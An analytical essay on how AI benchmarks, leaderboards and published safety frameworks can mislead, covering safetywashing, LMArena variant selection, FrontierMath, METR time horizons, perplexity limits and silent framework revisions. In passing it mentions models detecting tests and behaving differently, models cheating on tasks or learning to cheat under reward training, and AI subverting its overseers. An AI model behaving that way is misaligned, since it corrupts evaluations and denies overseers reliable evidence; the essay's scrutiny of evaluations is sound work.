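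In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one's designers said it measured, then used rank correlations to check whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks give identical rankings, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

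Tests of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning mostly agreed with each other, but safety tests often didn't. Among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. But when two refusal tests rank models differently, a developer that can choose between the tests can also choose the ranking, and a reader who sees only one result has little idea how the model would have done on the other test.

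Desai and colleagues found that a shared marking method predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some look for an exact answer, and others ask a second language model to judge a free response. The coefficient for a shared marking method was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers divided the benchmarks into only two groups, those marked by a language model and all the rest, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

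BBQ tests models for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads carelessly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model, so a published improvement may just mean that the new model reads better.

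Well-designed safety tests can avoid this. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that turn down harmless requests, which refusal tests would miss. As the designers expected, models that score well on refusal tend to score badly on over-refusal. Scores on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, also agreed far more with scores in its own group than with those in any group of capability tests.

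### Safety scores that rise with general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed an overlap between safety and capability. The researchers combined the results of about a dozen capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test followed their ranking on the capability score, after setting every safety test so that a higher result meant safer behaviour.

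| Safety test | Intended subject | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | A comparison for the ambiguous questions | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

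A developer could raise its scores on the top three by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress. The two halves of BBQ show how much the choice of questions matters. BBQ's designers included the clear questions only for comparison, yet Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a safety metric.

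The choice of formula can matter just as much. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers can measure calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the actual answers, or with calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the share of correct answers. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while calibration error's was only 0.20. A company that reported the Brier score could therefore claim better calibration almost every time it released a more accurate model.

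A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability can't show whether safety work had any effect. It can still be useful, because more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. The models in the 2024 study are now very old, but Desai and colleagues found a similar overlap for ethics benchmarks, and their main results held for models from before and after October 2024.

Designers of safety tests also tend to look for known dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks with fixed triggers, such as a standard list of harmful requests. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines.

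They suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often people make the request in practice. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Self-harm came up in about 0.05% of a sample of real conversations, and sexual content in 5.93%. The estimated rates of unrefused requests are therefore

self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 90,000

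sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 1 in 110

(The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The two categories look fairly similar by refusal rate, but their exposure differs by a factor of about 800. Neither measure accounts for how severe the harm would be.

Yu and colleagues also tested their approach on chatbots' answers to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave below-standard answers 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT handles about 20 times as many of these conversations, and after weighting failures by severity, they estimated that the burden for OpenAI's model was 14 times higher. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the failure rate, but a public health official needs the burden, which depends on rough guesses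 about usage that the companies could replace with real data.

### The best of 27

A company can also improve its score by taking the same test many times and publishing only one result. Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, became the best-known ranking of language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players.

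*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 2 million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of that year. A company could see the ratings of all its variants and keep the low ratings private. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and whose own experience with the site prompted the study.

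Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are equally good. Each variant's rating is its true level plus a random error, because a different set of visitors happened to vote on it. The standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest rating will on average exceed the true level by the following amounts:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best rating, in standard errors |
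|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a model's win rate is 0.5/√3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. That is roughly 6 points on the site's scale, so the highest of 27 such scores would be about 13 points too high, and the error would be larger with fewer votes.

In a rebuttal, Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the result of this simple calculation. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much bigger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, which is a fair criticism of the simulation. But real variants do differ, so a company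 can gain more than 11 points by choosing among them, and part of that gain will reflect a better model.

The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the uncertainty intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap is ordinary when each rating has a standard error of about 11. But a company can still use a chance difference like this to advertise a higher rank.

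LMArena's better argument is that the error shrinks as new visitors vote on the published model. If the winning variant keeps its first 3,000 votes and gets 3,000 more, the 13-point excess falls to about 6. The site's May 2025 policy, which LMArena had discussed with its critics, still lets companies test private variants. If a company tests more than 10 at once, its score is labeled "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. A company that tests exactly 10 gets no label, even though its best rating will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time.

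The researchers also complained about unequal access to data. Companies whose models appear in more contests see more of the questions that visitors ask, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. When the researchers replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning examples with data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on the leaderboard itself. The experiment does show that a developer with the right data can train for this kind of question.

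Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating was for an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. The Decoder also reported that Yann LeCun, while leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

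The same methods would work on a safety test. A developer that wanted a low score for a dangerous ability could run the test 27 times and report the lowest result, which would on average be two standard errors below the true level. It could also test one configuration and release another. A reader can rule out either practice only by knowing how many times the developer ran the test and exactly which model it tested.

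### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It kept the problems unpublished so that no developer could train on them. OpenAI had paid for the work, and its contract stopped Epoch from disclosing this until about when OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, while Epoch held back the rest. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch also accepted that it should have been more open with the contributors.

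OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have let the model think for longer, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also released a different version of o3 from the one it tested in December. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

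A better check would have been to compare o3's results on the problems OpenAI had seen with its results on equally hard problems OpenAI hadn't seen. If the scores were similar, access had probably not helped. But nobody could make that comparison until Epoch created and protected the second set, and outsiders had no reason to ask for one until the funding became public. Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might well have been smaller or never existed, so a ban on company funding would have drawbacks. Promptly disclosing who paid and who had seen the answers would have had very few drawbacks.

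### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, is the most influential measure of AI progress from outside AI companies. Fox describes the method in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then gives the tasks to a model. It estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

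The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

A model with a horizon of 10 hours and a k of 0.87 has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task, about an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 23% chance on a 40-hour task. Someone who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time would therefore give its horizon as 2 hours. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons, but people usually quote the longer 50% horizon.

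The time horizon measure became popular for good reasons. Most benchmarks stop being useful as models' scores approach 100%, but a time horizon has no upper limit as long as somebody can supply longer tasks. It also expresses ability in hours, which people without technical training can understand. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

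The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need for the tasks, which are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. A 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for 10 hours or replace a person for a working day. METR's researcher Thomas Kwa published a note in January 2026 to correct misinterpretations, according to METR's website.

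METR's choice of tasks also affects the trend. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original figures had taken people eight hours or less. When METR added longer tasks and removed faulty ones at the start of 2026, its estimate of the rate of progress rose. METR made the change openly and for good reasons, but the change shows that an independent evaluator also has discretion. Another example is METR's treatment of cheating, which greatly affected its result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

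Models soon outgrew the new tasks as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR could only describe the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what the tasks could measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They were also improving on work that is hard to score.

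This means the measure takes a lot of work to maintain. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 27 hours each and asked three people to do every one, the work would take 4,050 hours, or about two years full-time for one person. At the current rate, the horizon would pass 54 hours within four months. The time people take will also be a less useful measure on tasks where models already do better than the people who set the standard. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes any evaluator's results less reliable.

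Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that models often saturate leading benchmarks within two years. They want governments and philanthropists to pay for continuous testing outside the frontier companies, including tests with new questions every month and question sets under strict access controls. A company would find such testing much harder to influence than a single famous benchmark, though the evaluators would still need access to the latest models.

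### Perplexity as a limit

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

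A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had a probability of 1/2, the model's surprise is 1 bit. A probability of 1/4 means 2 bits, and 1/8 means 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise:

perplexity = 2^(average bits per token)

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its average surprise is (1 + 2 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2 bits, and its perplexity is 2² = 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

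There is a reasonable case for using perplexity. It improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, so a company can forecast roughly when it will reach a limit. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to write harder problems or pay experts to solve them. Evaluators can also use text written after the model finished training, which removes the risk that the model has already seen the test material.

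Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models. The switch might also make them less safe, since models rewarded for results sometimes learn to cheat.

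Kaplan is right that the measure is easy to game. A company under a limit would want its perplexity to look worse, and it could do this by making the model's probabilities a little more even. The model's first choice for each token would stay the same, so its most likely answers wouldn't change. Companies would also have to agree on which version of a model to test, because training a model to be a helpful assistant often makes it worse at predicting other text.

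Comparisons between companies need a further rule because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model splits a page into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, or 2 bits per token, for a total of 500 bits. Another splits the same page into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 5, or about 2.32 bits per token, for a total of 464 bits. The second model predicted the page better despite its higher perplexity. Counting bits per character would correct for the difference in tokens.

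Human performance does not provide a natural limit for perplexity either. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next token for years, so the companies would have to choose a number by comparing existing models with each other. That number would also be a poor guide to danger because, as Yu and colleagues note in another context, perplexity measures how well a model fits particular text and does not directly estimate the risk of harm once people are using it.

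Both companies have a stake in a perplexity limit, because it would restrict a company that depends on ever larger initial training runs more than one whose strength is reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell which of the two would lose more, and they can't easily check the published figures because companies rarely let customers see a model's full probabilities. Perplexity could still be a useful warning sign alongside other tests, but a limit based on perplexity alone would leave too many ways around it.

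### What only the developer can count

Benchmarks can't measure some of the most important facts about AI progress. In its account of how AI builds AI, Anthropic argues that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. That is surely right, and it also means that the companies control the evidence.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

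An AI rater can misjudge who led a piece of work, and it may be too generous to another version of itself. The February estimate is somewhat reassuring, because it should have been well above 1% if the raters often credited Claude with work that people had led. This assumes that the same raters judged both months by the same standard. It is also unclear what "led" means and, as with the company's figure for code, how much small tasks count. Outside researchers could resolve much of this by independently rating a sample of projects.

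The 26% also gives a different impression from the 90% share of code in Anthropic's securities filing, and from the company's report that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. All three can be true, so a company can emphasise the 90% to investors and the lack of a sustained doubling to people worried about safety.

Outsiders may lack access to both the test and the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased system that Anthropic called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. METR, which saw some of Anthropic's internal material, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* that an earlier risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

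*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would reduce dependence on a company's choice of headline figure. Companies would track most of them, but the paper also suggests ways for governments and other organisations to take part. The table compares some of the main proposals.

| Measure | What it could show | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research | Design the questions |
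| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from doing research to checking it | Supply time-tracking software |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How many important choices people still make | Design surveys; governments receive confidential reports |
| Cases of AI subverting its overseers | Whether the work needs closer supervision | Governments receive confidential reports |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Estimate from public sources |
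| Division of computing between uses | How much goes into research | Estimate from public sources; governments receive confidential reports |
| Share of spending on capital | Whether machines are replacing staff | Governments receive confidential reports |

The figures that outsiders can estimate on their own are the least direct. For example, a company might employ fewer researchers because AI does their work or because it is short of money. Surveys are more direct, but they rely on people judging their own productivity, which they can do badly. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their effect.

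Randomised comparisons like METR's are more reliable, and Chan and colleagues propose them but warn that they take much more effort. Chan and colleagues also propose checking past work to see how many AI errors got through human review. This would probably be the most informative measure of oversight and the most embarrassing to publish, so a company is unlikely to disclose it voluntarily.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because each has different weaknesses. For example, if a company gave AI more control over important decisions while reviewers were finding more faults in the AI's work, the two trends together would be more worrying than either alone. A developer that published only the increase in AI control could present it as a success.

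Sarma and colleagues agree that the companies are best placed to monitor the automation of their own research, and think that outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also see why a company might not want to go first: doing so would give competitors useful information and might attract regulators, while companies that measured nothing would look no worse than before. They suggest industry commitments or government-run agreements on sharing information. Chan and colleagues propose a version in which governments collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets but also hide which company was moving fastest.

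## What comparisons of published safety documents reveal

Outsiders can't count how much of a company's research AI does, but they can count what the company promises in public. Researchers do this by content analysis, a method of turning text into data. They choose a unit, such as a promise, write a codebook that defines each category, and put every unit into a category. Several coders usually work on the same text, because a result that changes with the coder is worth little. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, compares their disagreements with what chance would produce:

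alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

If two coders disagree on 10% of units and chance alone would make them disagree on 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, considers anything below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions.

Content analysis can show what a developer wrote and whether it later changed the text, but not what its staff did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

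### Changes that developers did not announce

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu asked how much a reader could learn about a revised safety framework from the developer's own account of the revision. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, then traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions by seven of those developers.

A commitment is any statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments found only in the new version counted as additions. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence, and not just its wording.

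Zhu then read the developer's changelog, blog post or other account of the revision. Zhu coded a change as announced if a reader of that account alone would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its group but gave no direction or substance, and silent otherwise. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months. Zhu coded the changelog's phrase "adjusting the update cadence" as a partial announcement.

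The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. This gives

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 = 64%

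lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

with 95% intervals of 59–69% and 26–35%. In the table, "weakened" includes removals and relocations, and its percentage leaves out additions.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
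| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The companies' changelogs left out some important changes. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, but it later kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog covered this change.

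Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. It replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Losing such a number matters because Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depended on reading "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling. Meta, by contrast, openly reported that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

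A developer can also change a document without changing its version number. Meta had done this to its framework by late March 2025, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the abilities of existing frontier models.

### Which way the changes went

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in all 12 revisions, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counted changes that partly strengthened and partly weakened a commitment as weakenings, but the share is still 70% without them.

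The 75% figure excludes 173 additions. If every addition counts as a strengthening, only about 48% of all material changes were weakenings. Developers were loosening old promises while making many new ones. The percentages can't show whether this was a good exchange, since a new promise to publish a report does little to make up for losing a promise to pause.

Developers were less open about weakenings than about other changes. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%) and 94 of 151 additions (62%). Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, this would happen in seven or more revisions about 3.5% of the time. Some of the gaps are tiny, though. In Anthropic's revision to version 3.0, 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings were silent, and the second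 figure is based on four changes.

Decoupling predicts this pattern, but it nearly disappears on the lenient reading, under which developers left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention, naming the subject without telling readers that the commitment had become weaker. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and suggests that changelog writers may just be proud of the new measures.

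### How far to trust the coding

An AI model from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, accepted the rest after a spot check, and later re-examined 249 rows on which repeat runs of the model disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Anthropic models coded a sample of 50. No other human coded independently, and Zhu had also written the codebook and the hypothesis.

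There is no sign that the models favoured Anthropic. In the two Anthropic revisions traced, 103 of 117 changes to existing commitments (88%) count as weakenings, compared with 67% for the other developers.

The distinction between announced and partially announced changes is a more serious problem. The two other models reached an alpha of only about 0.6 on announcement status, below Krippendorff's minimum, and nearly all the differences between their codes and Zhu's involved that distinction. Their codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The finding about weakenings depends on the same distinction, so it is much less secure than the finding that developers leave a lot out.

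The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The two models' later classifications of which changes were completely silent matched Zhu's on 94% of the sample, so 30% is probably the better figure for the lenient rate.

The rates also depend on the unit counted, because a company that splits one promise into three has three chances to omit a change. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. Nobody has calculated a similar rate for another industry, so it is hard to say whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

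### A duty to list every change

Longer explanations weren't obviously more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet it failed to fully identify 58 of 86 material changes. Developers that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes, though eight revisions are too few to measure this well.

A redline is a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic published one for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu examined one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries missed or only partly described two of them. Readers of a redline must still work out which edits matter and whether they weaken a promise.

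Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. California and the EU already require some explanation of revisions, but a developer can meet those requirements by describing themes. The proposal would take little work, since the developer has both versions and knows what it changed. It might discourage some companies from revising outdated promises, but a company with a good reason for a change should be able to explain it.

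Readers also need earlier versions of these documents to check what changed. According to the changelog in Anthropic's compliance framework, the company revised its threshold for automated research on 8 June 2026 and again on 24 July. Five weeks later, it judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the matching threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn all three earlier versions of the framework from its portal, so outsiders couldn't check the changelog against the earlier text.

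### Scoring what the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and published the supporting quotation and their reasoning. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

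Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard was deliberately high, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that it did a third of what it should. A more useful figure is the 54% that a company would score by copying the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Because at least one company has already made each of these promises, it is hard to argue that they are impractical.

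All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger they hadn't already listed. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero.

The four groups of criteria count equally, and this decision affects the ranking. Without the governance group, the averages would be:

| Developer | All four groups | Without governance |
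|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42, an Emirati company, would fall from third to fifth. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They also took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal. A company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally do better on criteria SaferAI proposed, though neither fact shows that the scores are unfair.

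METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve developers without scoring them. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them a median of 20% for governance. The results differ because METR checked whether each framework addressed the subject, while Stelling and colleagues measured how much each company had promised. A company and its critics could therefore cite different results and both be accurate.

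Six of the twelve developers have since published new versions. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, and 93% of the changes to existing commitments in the next revision weakened them. Its first-place score therefore partly reflects promises it no longer makes. Zhu sensibly recommends naming the version when scoring a framework and scoring it again after a revision.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

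*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, including data sources, risk thresholds and water use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The fall in scores is partly due to changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team added indicators and made several others stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time. Comparing only the companies scored in both editions removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the new and stricter indicators. Among those companies, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

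When a company stops reporting a specific item, that is firmer evidence of declining disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, but it gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Such overlap probably inflated early scores on the GSM8K math test.

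Scores also depend on whether companies cooperate. In 2024 every company submitted its own report. In 2025 seven did, and the researchers gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. They may be more open in general, or they may know better where to find the answers.

### Developers' reports and outside studies

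*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers subjects that safety frameworks mostly leave out, such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. It scored 186 developer reports and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. A report got 0 if it didn't mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for enough detail to understand it. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

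Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected the material. They included developers' release reports whether or not these covered social impacts, but found outside studies by searching for evaluations of those impacts. Outside research that didn't address them was therefore left out rather than scored as zero. The comparison still helps someone looking for information on bias, because most of the detailed work is done outside the companies.

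Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the 2022 figure covers only four models. The average for bias reporting dropped to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 but was back at 1.09 a year later.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at developers. One said that companies avoid environmental reporting because they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but these remarks fit the economic prediction that companies will stay silent when disclosure would hurt them.

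Outsiders can't always supply the information developers leave out. They can test a public model for bias, but only the developer knows how much it pays its data workers or how much electricity a training run used. Just 8% of developer reports covered data and moderation labour, and almost no outside work did.

### Whether the graders agree

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have scores in all three studies. Their order is:

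| Rank among the four | Stelling and colleagues: framework promises | Wan and colleagues: transparency | Reuel and colleagues: social-impact reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google |
| 2 | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
| 3 | Meta | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 4 | Google | Meta | Anthropic |

The four companies' ranking on framework promises is the exact reverse of their ranking on social-impact reports. This would happen by chance one time in 24, and Meta beat Google by only one point on framework promises. Reuel and colleagues also averaged over several years of releases, which helps Meta because its older reports were fuller. Still, a company that wants to call itself a leader in openness can probably find a ranking to support it.

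Graders also disagree when their subjects are more similar. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind the same 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only promises in the framework, while other graders also credit safety research and model cards. Raters of corporate sustainability disagree for similar reasons.

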